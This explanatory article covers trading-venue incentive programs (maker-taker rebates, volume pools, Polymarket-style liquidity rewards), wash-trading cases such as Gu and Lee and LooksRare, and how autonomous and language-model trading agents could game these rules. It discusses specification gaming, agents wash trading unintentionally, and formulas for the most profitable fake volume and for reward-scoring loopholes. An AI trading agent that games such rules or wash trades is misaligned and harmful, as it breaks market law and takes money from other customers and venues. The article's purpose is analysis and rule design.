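# How autonomous trading agents can exploit incentive programs and market rules

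## How trading venues pay for activity and how agents trade on them

A trading venue is an exchange or platform where a computer matches buyers' and sellers' orders into trades. Venues include stock exchanges, cryptocurrency exchanges and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections. Venues compete for customers, and many pay people to trade or post orders. They also write the rules that determine what a contract pays when it ends. A trading agent is software that chooses and places orders itself. When its owner tells it to maximize profit, a payment from the venue counts the same as a gain from a good trade, and the agent may collect the payment without giving the venue what it wanted in return.

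Software has placed orders on exchanges for decades. Most documented cases of exploiting incentive programs and market rules in real markets involve people running scripts or unidentified operators. In 2026, several large brokers began allowing ordinary customers to let a language model trade in their accounts.

### The order book

Most venues keep an order book for each thing they trade, which is a list of current offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. If the highest offer to buy a certain share is $20.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $20.01, the one-cent gap is the spread. A trader who posts an offer to sell at $20.01 and waits is a maker. A trader who sends an order to buy at $20.01 trades immediately against the waiting offer and is a taker. The same trader can be a maker in one trade and a taker in the next.

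Waiting orders make a market liquid, meaning that someone who wants to trade can do so quickly and without pushing the price far. Makers take a risk by placing these orders. If bad news cuts the share's value to $19.50, a seller who reads it first can sell to a maker still offering to buy at $20.00, and the maker loses fifty cents on each share. The spread compensates makers for this risk, but on a quiet or new venue it may not be enough. Takers avoid an empty book, and their absence gives makers even less reason to post orders. Venues pay makers largely to break this cycle.

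### One trade in dollars

A rebate is money that a venue pays back per trade, often to the maker. US stock exchanges usually use a maker-taker schedule, in which the taker pays a fee and the exchange passes most of it on to the maker. The example below is a trade of 1,000 shares at $20.01. The fee is $0.0030 a share, the ceiling that MEMX (2026), a US stock exchange, asked regulators to keep for now for shares that trade in one-cent steps. The rebate of $0.0028 a share is invented.

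| Party | Price of the shares | Fee or rebate | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker (buys) | pays $20,010.00 | pays $3.00 | pays $20,013.00 |
| Maker (sells) | receives $20,010.00 | receives $2.80 | receives $20,012.80 |
| Venue | none | takes $3.00, pays out $2.80 | keeps $0.20 |

The rebate is a large part of the maker's profit, even though it is tiny compared with the $20,010 sale. If the maker bought those 1,000 shares a moment earlier at $20.00, also with a waiting order, it earns $10.00 from the spread and $5.60 from the two rebates, so more than a third of its $15.60 profit comes from the venue. The maker would still earn $5.60 if it sold at the price it paid, which is why some trading strategies are profitable only because of the fee schedule.

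The same schedule discourages one obvious abuse, trading with oneself. A person on both sides of a 1,000-share trade would pay $3.00 and receive $2.80, losing twenty cents. Self-trading becomes profitable once the venue, or anyone else, adds a further payment of more than twenty cents per 1,000 shares.

Regulators care about these sums because they distort other people's choices. The taker in the example saw a price of $20.01 but paid $20.013. Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, a law firm's account of the rules, lists that gap among the concerns of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. It also lists the concern that brokers may be tempted to send customers' orders wherever the rebate is highest. In 2024 the SEC voted to cut the maximum fee to $0.0010 a share for stocks priced at $1 or more. Exchanges and others challenged the change in court and lost in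 October 2025, according to *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*, from the regulatory news site FindKnowDo. MEMX then asked for more time, and in June 2026 the SEC postponed the compliance deadline by a year, to November 2027. The agency could propose further changes to the same body of rules in early 2027, according to Lyudvig (2026) in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*. If the lower cap takes effect, a venue that still kept its $0.20 could pay the maker only $0.80 in the trade above, and buying and then selling the 1,000 shares would earn $11.60 instead of $15.60.

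### What a rule can pay on

A maker rebate is one kind of payment on volume, in which the venue pays more the more someone trades. Other kinds include lower fees for customers who pass a monthly volume threshold, and points or tokens that a crypto exchange hands out for each dollar traded. The venue wants to attract people who have a reason to trade apart from these payments, but it can count only the shares, contracts or dollars traded.

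A venue can also pay a liquidity reward for orders left waiting in the book. The reward typically depends on the order's size, how close it is to the best price and how long it stays. The venue hopes these orders will be there when takers need them. Makers earn a rebate only after a trade, so they have to bear the risk of trading, but they can earn a liquidity reward on orders that never trade.

Traders can also make money when a contract settles. Many contracts end on a fixed date and pay according to a price, a vote or a written description of an event. A contract might pay $1 if a share index closes above 5,000 and nothing otherwise. The money usually comes from the trader on the other side of the contract, and the venue only transfers it. An agent that wins an undeserved settlement therefore takes money from another customer, who may have predicted the event correctly, whereas an undeserved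 liquidity reward comes mostly out of a marketing budget.

### Three kinds of trading agent

The simplest agent is a fixed script that applies rules written by a person, such as buying $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2 percent in a day. When a script collects a payment in a way the venue objects to, somebody probably wrote it to do so, though a carelessly written rule can have the same effect.

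Other agents learn a strategy by trial and error, without anyone writing it down. Their builders choose a formula that scores results, such as dollars gained per day. This formula is called a reward function, and is unrelated to a venue's rewards. The system tries many actions, usually in a simulated market at first, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. If rebates count among the dollars, training will strengthen whatever collects rebates, including methods the builders never thought of. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that poorly tuned reward functions could push AI agents toward decisions that hurt investors or markets. FINRA's reasoning about this risk applies whether or not such harm has happened yet.

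The newest agents are general-purpose language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, connected to tools that read account balances and place orders. The owner writes instructions in ordinary English, and the model works out the trades. The model can also read a fee schedule, the terms of a reward program or the wording of a contract, and act on what it finds without training on that market. A script cannot do this, and a system that learns by trial and error would have to chance on a profitable way to use the rules.

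In practice, these kinds of agents overlap. A language model can write a fixed script and leave it running, and people already use models in roughly this way.

### Who can give a language model an account

Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own agents on May 27. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside services. An agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds, though it can read the customer's other Robinhood accounts. It may trade without asking first if the customer has told it to. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives sample instructions, such as rebalancing a portfolio to 20 percent in one stock and 80 percent in another. The broker places all the risk on the customer and says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend,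 or audit" the agents.

At first the agents could trade only stocks. Options followed within weeks, and an undated guide from the comparison site Finder also lists crypto as available, but futures and event contracts as still unavailable. In the last week of September, Robinhood gave all of its roughly 29 million customers a built-in agent that needs no technical setup. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and can set a "Loop" that checks the market every morning or works through the night. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to seek approval.

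Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, launched its own version in June 2026. It lets an agent trade crypto itself and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on a price), either in an isolated portfolio or in the customer's main account. At launch, Coinbase said exact limits, such as a maximum trade size, were coming soon, and it planned to add prediction markets.

Similarly, on August 25 Scalable Capital became the first bank in Europe to let outside AI assistants trade real money for its clients, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). Interactive Brokers, whose clients include many experienced traders, followed in October, as Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. Its terms are stricter than most. A customer must first approve at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks,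 according to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. The agent may then trade stocks and stock options from a separate pot of cash, but it may not borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks, and the broker slows its orders. Charles Schwab has moved even more slowly, with a pilot, also from October, that admits one AI model and bars it from moving client money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

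It is hard to tell how much these agents trade. Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July and more than 150,000 by late September. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times per account, which seems too many for trades alone, so the figure probably includes requests for data. The Information's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* (2026) found that customers in July were mostly experimenting. Some used the agents only for research, and some set different agents against each other to see which did better.

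A brokerage account also doesn't automatically give an agent access to a venue's payments. Robinhood charges no commission on stock trades. The Information explains that it earns money from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends customers' orders, and those firms hope to recover the cost partly from the spread. So when an agent on Robinhood trades a stock more often, the extra payments go to Robinhood. An agent on Coinbase has more direct access to the incentives because Coinbase runs its own exchange. An owner who can program a little doesn't need any of these products, since many venues let customers' software connect directly.

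### What counts as gaming

Gaming a rule means collecting a payment or settlement that its wording allows without providing what the venue wanted in return. To see what counts as gaming, suppose a venue splits $100 a day among everyone who keeps an order open within one cent of the best price, and allows each person one account.

One agent posts orders all day at prices where it is willing to trade. Takers use them, and the agent collects its share. Even if its owner cares only about the $100, this is not gaming, because the venue got what it paid for. Another agent posts orders only in hours when hardly anyone trades. This is gaming because the agent meets the terms, which don't restrict hours, but gives takers almost no benefit. Someone else opens five accounts to collect five shares. This breaks the rule outright, so the venue can refuse to pay without arguing about the rule's purpose.

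Wash trading can look like the dead-hours case, but it is usually illegal, whatever the payment formula counts. A wash trade is arranged so that no one takes a real position or market risk, usually because the same owner is both buyer and seller. It can still fully satisfy a formula that counts shares traded, because the shares did trade. The phrase "legal but against the spirit" therefore fits only some of the ways traders collect these payments. Judging any one of them requires considering the law and the venue's whole rulebook as well as the payment clause.

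Robinhood's lawyers evidently thought an agent might wash trade without being told to. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms under which employees tested the built-in agent before its release, forbids wash trading, among other practices. It warns that the agent's own orders "may give rise to such conduct" and makes the tester responsible even if the conduct was unintended. If one owner runs two competing agents on the same order book, one may sell just as the other buys. They can thus accidentally create a self-match, a trade between two orders from the same account or owner.

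The harder disputes are about purpose, which venues often don't put in writing. A difficult case is the broker who sends orders to the exchange with the highest rebate. The exchange offered the rebate to attract orders, and it did, so the broker hasn't gamed it under the definition above. The customer may still get a worse deal, so a payment can do harm even when it works as the venue intended, while some gaming does little harm to anyone except the venue that wrote the loose rule.

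### Specification gaming

AI researchers use a closely related term, specification gaming, for when a system satisfies the objective its designers stated but not the one they had in mind. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Researchers trained a system by trial and error to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the objective, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race, but its scores averaged about 20 percent higher than those of human players.

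A liquidity reward resembles the game's score because the venue uses something countable to stand for something it values. But the boat race had one set of designers, while a market has at least two parties who state objectives. The venue writes the payment rule, and the owner writes the agent's instructions. An agent that collects rewards for useless orders defeats the venue's purpose but may be doing exactly what its owner wanted. It fails its owner only if the owner meant something narrower than "maximize profit", such as profit from honest trading, and didn't say so in the instructions.

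## Payments for trading volume and wash trading

When a venue pays for trading volume, one person with two accounts can supply that volume alone. One account posts an order, the other takes it, and the owner ends up holding what they held before, minus fees and plus the venue's payment. If the payment is a fixed amount per share or contract, trading with oneself pays when

payment > fees + residual risk

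with all three measured per share or contract. Residual risk is the average loss from things going wrong along the way. A stranger may fill the waiting order first, the price may move before the owner can trade back, or a broker may freeze the account with the money in it.

Wash trading loses money on an ordinary maker-taker exchange because the taker's fee is larger than the maker's rebate. But this protection only works if whoever collects the rebate also pays the fee. In February 2021, a trader in Florida found a way to collect the rebate without paying the fee.

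### The Gu and Lee case

The SEC (2021) sued Suyun Gu and his friend Yong Lee in September 2021. Gu ran a business reselling nutritional supplements and had once developed trading systems for financial firms. According to the complaint, he followed a congressional hearing at which a broker's chief executive said the firm had pioneered options trading without contract fees. Fortune (2021) identified the broker as Robinhood. Gu concluded from this testimony that Robinhood didn't charge its customers the fees that exchanges charge takers. He also had an account at a broker that passed both exchange fees and rebates on to customers.

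Gu posted orders from that account and filled them from the Robinhood one. For each contract, the exchange charged the taker 50 cents and paid the maker 53 cents, adding three cents of its own to attract orders. The first broker kept 10 of the 53 cents and gave Gu 43. A wholesale trading firm that handled Robinhood's orders paid the 50-cent fee. If Gu had paid it himself, he would have lost seven cents a contract even before commissions.

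In one example from the complaint, Gu sold 500 put option contracts to himself and bought them back within 35 seconds. He collected $430 in rebates, and his position didn't change. Put options give their holder the right to sell shares at a set price. Gu chose options with a set price so far from the market price that he expected nobody else to want them, which lowered the risk of another trader filling his orders. He testified that exchanges pay rebates "to promote liquidity on that particular exchange" and that his "intent was to trade against [him]self."

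| | Gu | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Wash trades | about 11,430 | about 2,360 |
| Contracts traded | about 2.9 million | about 405,000 |
| Rebates received | at least $1,370,000 | at least $174,000 |
| Net gain after commissions and fees | at least $668,671 | at least $51,334 |

Commissions and other fees took about half of Gu's rebates and 70 percent of Lee's. Lee's margin was about 13 cents a contract, so a slightly higher commission would have made his trading unprofitable. The harm also went beyond the firms that paid. The SEC (2021) alleged in its press release that the false volume drew other traders into contracts that hardly anyone was really trading.

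Two brokers froze the men's accounts on March 4, two weeks after Gu began. Lee stopped, but Gu moved to other brokers, misled them about his strategy, and traded through the accounts of a relative and two acquaintances until mid-April. He made about $178,000 of his total in this second round.

Lee settled immediately, without admitting or denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Yong Lee* (2021) ordered him to give up his $51,334 gain and pay $515 in interest and a $25,000 penalty, in five installments. Gu fought the case and lost without a trial on September 6, 2024, as Perera (2024) reported in *SEC Wins Suit Against Trader Who Reaped 'Maker-Taker' Fees*. According to Investment Executive, the court later ordered him to pay about $1.3 million, made up of $621,000 in gains, an equal penalty, and interest.

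Gu planned his trades, but a trading agent with accounts at two such brokers could find the same way to profit without its owner planning anything. The profit depends on both brokers' fee schedules, so a person or program would find it only by comparing them.

### Sharing a fixed pool

Some venues set aside a fixed sum and divide it among traders by volume. Kalshi, a US prediction market, offered such pools from September 2025 to September 2026. In an example on its help page *Volume Incentive Program*, a trader who supplies 10 percent of the volume in a market with a $1,000 pool receives $100.

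Pools change the arithmetic because each fake trade dilutes the payment for all the others. Let R be the pool, V the genuine volume, w the fake volume one harvester adds, and c the cost of each dollar of counted volume. Then

profit = R·w/(V + w) − c·w

The first fake dollar earns about R/V, and each one after it earns less. The harvester should stop when the next dollar would earn exactly what it costs, which happens when R·V/(V + w)² = c. Solving for w gives the most profitable amount of fake volume:

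w = √(RV/c) − V

This w is positive only if R/V is greater than c, so faking volume is profitable only if the reward pool per dollar of genuine volume exceeds the cost of a fake dollar. Substituting this w into the first formula gives a profit of (√R − √(cV))².

Suppose a venue divides $10,000 a day among traders in proportion to their volume. Genuine volume is $1 million, and each dollar of fake volume costs a tenth of a cent. A wash trader profits most by adding about $2.16 million of fake volume. The wash trader spends $2,162 and collects $6,838, for a profit of about $4,675. Genuine traders, who were meant to receive the whole pool, share the remaining $3,162.

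A lone harvester stops there because more fake volume would dilute the rewards on their own earlier trades. A newcomer has no earlier trades to dilute, so competition increases fake volume. The table shows the outcome when several identical harvesters each choose their best amount, given what the others do.

| Harvesters | Fake volume | Combined costs | Combined profit | Left for genuine traders |
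|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.16 million | $2,162 | $4,675 | $3,162 |
| 2 | $4.85 million | $4,854 | $3,438 | $1,708 |
| 5 | $7.24 million | $7,243 | $1,544 | $1,213 |
| 10 | $8.11 million | $8,110 | $793 | $1,098 |
| No limit | nears $9 million | near $9,000 | near $0 | nears $1,000 |

Ten harvesters spend most of the pool on the costs of collecting it. The venue may not mind if those costs are its own trading fees. In the last row, it would then pay out $10,000, collect $10,000 in fees from real and fake trades together, and be able to advertise ten times its true volume.

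Threshold bonuses tempt a different group, real customers who are just short of the threshold. Say a venue pays $500 to anyone who trades $1 million in a month, and faking a dollar of volume again costs a tenth of a cent. Someone starting from zero would spend $1,000 to win $500. A customer with $600,000 of genuine trades needs only $400,000 of fake ones, which cost $400, and comes out $100 ahead.

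In August 2026, staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees prediction markets and other derivatives, warned exchanges in a letter that incentive programs with steep tiers and threshold bonuses can lead people "to trade solely to reach volume targets," as quoted by InGame. The staff also objected to unlimited rebates and to programs that guarantee a profit, according to a law-firm summary, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026). The letter is guidance under existing law, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*, but staff asked exchanges to review their old programs and file any changes by September 14.

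### LooksRare

The clearest example of harvesters overrunning a shared pool is LooksRare, a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital items traded on a blockchain. LooksRare opened in January 2022 to compete with OpenSea, the dominant NFT marketplace, and gave out a set number of its own tokens, called LOOKS, every day. Each trader's share of the day's tokens equaled their share of the marketplace's total trading volume, according to *A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022). This is the pool in the model above, but the dollar value of the payment could change overnight.

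NFTs are well suited to harvesting rewards for trading volume because they have no clear market value. Two accounts with the same owner can trade an NFT back and forth at any price they can fund, so a few trades can generate more volume than thousands of genuine ones.

La Morgia and colleagues searched the Ethereum blockchain for NFTs that circulated within a closed group of accounts. They confirmed most cases of wash trading by checking whether the accounts had no net gain or loss from the trades, or whether a common account had sent them money or received money from them. By January 18, wash trades made up 84.79 percent of LooksRare's $3.9 billion in volume and involved only 534 NFTs. On OpenSea, which did not reward trading volume, the share was 0.49 percent.

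In one case, two accounts traded the same NFT eight times in less than an hour, at prices of roughly $2 million to $3 million. They paid about $388,000 in fees and collected LOOKS tokens worth $1.49 million, for a profit of $1.1 million. The reward was nearly 8 percent of the volume, while LooksRare's fee was 2 percent. In the model, competition continues until the reward equals the fee, so there was room for more wash traders. The amount of money needed to take part may have kept them out.

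About 80 percent of the operations that claimed rewards on LooksRare made money, for a total of roughly $417 million. This figure values the tokens at their price on the day traders claimed or spent them, and selling so many would probably have lowered the price. Operations lost money when the token's price fell sharply or when the marketplace's total volume that day was unusually high. Under the pool formula, a trader who guesses the day's volume too low can expect the second kind of loss.

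*Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period, 2022 to 2023. It attributed 94.5 percent of volume to wash trading at LooksRare and 84.2 percent at X2Y2, which also paid for volume. The shares were lower at the marketplaces it classed as paying no rewards, 25.1 percent at OpenSea and 29.9 percent at Blur. The OpenSea figure is hard to trust because the paper's table lists OpenSea's volume as 37 billion ether, hundreds of times more than exists.

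The timing is better evidence that the rewards caused the wash trading. *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023) found that NFT wash trading peaked on January 11, 2022, the day after LooksRare launched. Niu and colleagues found that the wash-traded share of LooksRare's volume fell from 98.2 percent to 69.5 percent over the following year, as the marketplace cut its daily rewards. The model predicts this fall because, with unlimited competition, the fake share is 1 − cV/R, which shrinks as the reward pool shrinks.

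### Capping rebates at the fees paid

Given the break-even condition, an exchange can make wash trading unprofitable by never paying back more than a trade costs. *Trading Rewards*, from the crypto derivatives exchange dYdX, lists "Self-trading should not be profitable" among its goals, and dYdX (2023) limited the reward to 90 percent of the net fees on each trade. Under this rule, people who trade with themselves lose at least ten cents on every dollar of net fees. The cap works no matter how many accounts they have or whether anyone knows who owns them, so it is more reliable than any rule that depends on identifying the owner.

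However, a cap must cover every payment connected with the trade. If a trader gets 90 percent of the fee refunded and another 20 percent from a different promotion, the trade is profitable again. A cap can also fail when the trader collecting the rebate isn't the one paying the fee. In the Gu case, the exchange paid out three cents more than it took in, so a cap would have required a smaller rebate. But cutting the rebate to 50 cents, or even 45, would not have stopped Gu, who wasn't paying the fee. Some people also fake volume for other reasons, such as making a coin look popular, and a 90 percent refund lets them do it for a tenth of the fees.

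Competition between venues also gives them a reason to drop caps. dYdX has since switched off its capped reward by setting a multiplier in the formula to zero, according to its *Rewards, Fees and Parameters*. In October 2025 it refunded all fees for people trading through its own interface and divided another $1 million among them in proportion to the fees they had paid. dYdX's *Fee-Free Trading & $1M Rewards* advertised dYdX as the cheapest venue for its type of contract. With a full refund, c falls almost to zero, and the most profitable amount of fake volume grows without limit. Instead of a cap, dYdX relied on a contractor, Chaos Labs, to detect wash trading. FCoin, a crypto exchange that opened in 2018, had also refunded traders' fees in full, using its own token, and within weeks it reported more volume than the largest established exchanges.

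Kalshi capped its volume pools differently, at half a cent per contract for each participant. It said in its CFTC filing, *August 2025 Volume Incentive Program* (2025), that the cap was meant to help avoid distorting prices. The cap also limits participants to a small rebate per contract, even when a large pool is offered in an empty market. An owner with an account on each side of a trade could still collect up to a cent per contract, so the cap makes wash trading unprofitable only where the two accounts' combined fees exceed that amount.

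The same filing let Kalshi expel anyone whose participation was abusive or "in any way inconsistent with the purpose of the Program." A clause like this covers gaming that people didn't anticipate when they wrote the payment formula, but it works only if the program's purpose is clear. Kalshi's stated purpose was to improve prices by increasing volume and liquidity, and fake trades fit part of that purpose because they increase volume.

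### Fees, self-match blocks and identity checks

Charging higher fees raises c. In the worked example, faking volume stops being profitable once each counted dollar costs one cent, because the pool offers one cent per genuine dollar. At that fee, however, genuine traders pay $10,000 and get $10,000 back, so the pool only refunds their fees. If payments depend on volume alone, a venue cannot pay real customers more than it charges them without also making wash trading profitable. Higher fees may also drive real customers away, and a smaller V makes faking volume more attractive.

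NFT markets offer some evidence on whether fees deter wash trading, though most of it is weak. LooksRare charged 2 percent and X2Y2 charged 0.5 percent, yet wash trading dominated both, probably because the rewards were much larger than either fee. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that many traders still appeared to be exploiting the rewards at LooksRare even after it raised its fees and capped the daily amount. In a case study in *NFTDisk* (2023), which presents a tool for spotting wash trades, one NFT investor looked at a few collections and concluded that royalties, a payment to the creator on each sale, discouraged wash trading.

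Venues can also block self-matches by rejecting or canceling an order that would trade with another from the same account. This prevents accidental trades between agents with the same owner, but does little against anyone who can open another account. La Morgia and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of NFT wash trading took place within a single account, compared with 96 percent in earlier research on ordinary crypto tokens. They suggest that the difference arose because some NFT marketplaces don't let an account buy from itself. About 60 percent of the NFT cases used exactly two accounts, so most wash traders seem to have needed only one extra account to get around the rule.

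A stricter rule applies to owners instead of accounts. Kalshi's terms for a 2024 program for market makers (firms that agree to keep orders in the book) excluded trades within the same firm, "by direct or indirect means," from any incentive. But it is hard to find out which accounts have the same owner. In the Gu case, the two orders reached the exchange through different firms, and neither order had to include the customer's name.

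Verifying identity helps with this, and rules about owners have little effect on a venue where anyone can open an account anonymously. Gu's brokers knew their customers' names, but he borrowed accounts from people who had passed the identity checks themselves. In April 2026 the SEC accused another trader, Harsh Patel, of using at least ten accounts at three brokers, and further accounts as brokers closed earlier ones. The claims are still allegations and concern manipulated prices, not rebates, but the problem for brokers is the same. Identity checks also can't stop two separate people from agreeing to trade back and forth and split the reward.

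Limits on how much each account can claim may even make harvesting worse, because they give a harvester a reason to open more accounts. When a pool pays strictly by volume, splitting the same volume across five accounts gains nothing. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026) therefore combines such limits with random audits and delayed payment for valuable rewards, and concludes that these measures can make harvesting unprofitable but not impossible. Delay gives a venue time to connect the accounts before it pays. Gu's brokers took two weeks to notice him, and by then he had collected more than $1.1 million in rebates. It is largely unknown how well such combinations work against determined traders, since there is little academic work on rewards that resist gaming. *ZAPs* (2026) calls this work "thin," even though crypto projects distribute very large sums through reward programs.

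## Payments for orders that wait in the book

A venue can avoid paying for fake trades by paying for waiting orders instead, since trading with a second account does not increase a liquidity reward. But an order is only an offer, and its maker can usually withdraw it before anyone accepts. The venue therefore has to work out which orders a taker could have traded against.

Prediction markets especially need these rewards because they keep listing new contracts, and each one starts with an empty book. Polymarket, the largest prediction market, publishes its full scoring formula. The formula began as an adaptation of an earlier dYdX program, according to an early Polymarket overview.

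### Polymarket's scoring formula

Each rewarded market on Polymarket has its own reward pool, which the venue divides among makers once a day. A market usually has two contracts, Yes and No, and the one that turns out right pays $1. The scoring described in Polymarket's documentation starts from the midpoint, the price halfway between the best offers to buy and sell. Orders below a minimum size don't count toward the midpoint, so nobody can shift it with a tiny order.

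Each order gets a weight that depends on its distance from the midpoint:

weight = b × ((v − s)/v)²

Here s is the order's distance from the midpoint, v is the largest distance at which orders count, and b is a multiplier, which is 1 in the documentation's example. The order's score is its weight times its number of shares. If v is three cents, an order one cent from the midpoint has a weight of 0.44, and an order two cents away has a weight of 0.11. Moving an order from two cents away to one cent away quadruples the pay, but it also makes a better-informed trader more likely to take the order.

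The formula then sorts each maker's orders into two sides. An offer to buy Yes at 49 cents is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 51 cents, because exactly one of the two contracts will pay $1. The first side therefore consists of offers to buy Yes and sell No, and the second consists of offers to sell Yes and buy No. The documentation gives an example with a midpoint of 50 cents and a v of three cents.

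| Side | Shares | Distance from midpoint | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 cent | 0.444 | 44.4 |
| First | 200 | 2 cents | 0.111 | 22.2 |
| First | 100 | 1 cent | 0.444 | 44.4 |
| **First side total** | | | | **111.1** |
| Second | 100 | 1.5 cents | 0.250 | 25.0 |
| Second | 100 | 2 cents | 0.111 | 11.1 |
| Second | 200 | 0.5 cents | 0.694 | 138.9 |
| **Second side total** | | | | **175.0** |

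If A and B are the two totals, the maker's score is

the larger of min(A, B) and max(A, B)/c

The first term counts only the weaker side, so a maker gains nothing by adding orders to the stronger one. The second term gives one-sided makers some credit, at a discount set by the constant c. In the example, the first term is 111.1. If c were 3, the second term would be 58.3, and the maker would score the larger of the two, 111.1. The score is the same for any c above about 1.6.

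The documentation's example contains an error that shows how much the two-sided rule matters. It lists an offer to buy Yes and an offer to sell No on the second side, though the formula counts both on the first. With both offers moved to the first side, that side totals 275 and the second totals 11.1. If c is 3, the maker's score would fall from 111.1 to 91.7, and all 91.7 would come from the one-sided term.

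Polymarket drops the one-sided term when the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90 cents. At these prices, a one-sided order can carry very little risk. Someone who offers to buy a contract for one cent can lose only one cent per share.

Polymarket samples the book once a minute, at a random moment, and divides each maker's score by the total for all makers. If the other makers' scores total 889, the maker in the example has a share of about 11 percent for that minute. Polymarket adds up each maker's shares over the day, which has up to 1,440 samples, and splits the pool in proportion to these sums.

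Because every minute counts equally, makers earn more per order when few others are quoting. Suppose a pool pays $144 a day, or ten cents a minute, and at least one maker is quoting in every minute. Ten equal makers who quote through the same eight busy hours earn $4.80 each, while a maker who quotes alone for eight quiet hours earns $48. One of Polymarket's stated aims is to encourage liquidity "throughout a market's entire lifecycle," and an order in a quiet hour serves that aim even if few people use it. Conduct that resembles the dead-hours gaming described earlier can therefore be an intended result at Polymarket, even if it would be gaming at another venue.

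Software can easily follow these incentives. Polymarket publishes each market's reward settings, trading volume and a measure of competition in machine-readable form, and it reports each account's earnings daily. Kalshi's *Where to find rewards and incentive info* describes an estimate, shown to eligible users, of what their waiting orders are likely to earn. A trading agent can therefore pick markets by their rewards without knowing anything about the events. If it learns by trial and error, it can also use the daily payment as a training score.

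### When a displayed order is no use to takers

Ignoring the spread, a maker's expected profit from a rewarded order is roughly

profit = reward − (chance of a bad fill × average loss per bad fill)

A bad fill is a trade at a price that news has already made wrong. A maker can game the reward by reducing this risk without lowering its score, for example by withdrawing orders whenever a taker is likely to want them. Venues can't simply punish withdrawals, because honest makers also cancel and replace their orders as news arrives.

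For some contracts, Kalshi lets firms with a market-maker agreement bid the smallest reward they would accept for meeting its requirements, according to Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*. Such an auction can still reward firms for avoiding trades, because the lowest bidder may be the firm that has found a way to meet the requirements with the least risk of trading, rather than the most skilled firm.

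Economists have long disagreed about whether an exchange should pay for orders. Earlier models assumed that it could pay only for completed trades, partly because it is hard to justify subsidizing an order that may never trade. *Liquidity Provision and Rebate Design in Option Markets* (Cohen, Drake and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the exchange can see exactly what a maker quotes and pay continuously while the orders wait. The exchange can then predict how the maker will respond to each payment schedule and choose one that narrows the spread instead of only increasing the number of trades. The paper proposes a three-step scheme that can set separate targets for different options, and tests it numerically with order-book data from Cboe, a large US options exchange.

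The best argument for paying for waiting orders applies to options that hardly anyone trades, such as those with a strike price far from the market price. A rebate on trades gives makers almost no reason to quote these options, but an exchange may still want prices available in case a customer arrives. However, takers are also least likely to test whether orders for these options are genuine, and Gu's wash trades relied on similar contracts.

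The model also leaves out most of the problems of reward programs. It has one maker, who posts one unit at a time at the best price or slightly better, so there is no shared pool to compete for and no reason to open extra accounts. Once a taker arrives, the trade goes through. The theory supports paying for orders when the exchange can observe the service it is buying, but real reward programs use only samples of the book.

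### Rules that make orders usable

Polymarket tries to tie rewards to risk by setting a minimum order age. In some of its markets, an order to trade immediately has to wait for a short delay before it can match. Without a minimum age, a maker could post an order, collect a score and withdraw it before any taker could trade against it. Makers' orders in these markets therefore start to earn only after they have waited as long as a taker would have to. In sports markets, the minimum age applies only once the game has started. Crypto and finance markets are exempt, so orders there count as soon as they enter the book.

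The timing of samples matters for the same reason. An order that appears for one second in every minute will, on average, be present for one in 60 samples taken at random moments. If the venue samples at known times, the order could be present for all of them. Gemini, a crypto exchange that also runs a prediction market, uses fixed times in its *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026). The program's rules allow Gemini to withhold rewards for quoting without a genuine intent to trade, but it would have to notice the pattern first. Random sampling makes the pattern unprofitable even if the venue doesn't notice it. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* takes a sample every second, which leaves much less time to withdraw an order between samples.

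Gemini's scoring also differs in that it adds the two sides together, provided the maker offers to buy and sell at least 100 contracts each, at prices no more than ten cents apart. Otherwise the maker scores nothing. Gemini removed its limit on size in November 2026, so a maker can put 100 contracts on one side and thousands on the other and get credit for all of them.

Polymarket has a separate program for perpetual futures, or perps, contracts that track a price and never expire. Under the rules in force until a change scheduled for November 25, 2026, the program combined the two sides, A and B, with a harmonic mean, 2AB/(A + B), which stays close to the smaller number and is zero if either side is empty. The table compares the three methods for a maker who splits 1,000 contracts between the two sides, all at the same distance from the midpoint. A balanced quote is 100 percent in each column,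 and the Polymarket event column uses a c of 3 and a midpoint between 10 and 90 cents.

| Split between sides | Polymarket events | Polymarket perps | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 900 and 100 | 60% | 36% | 100% |
| 1,000 and 0 | 67% | 0% | 0% |

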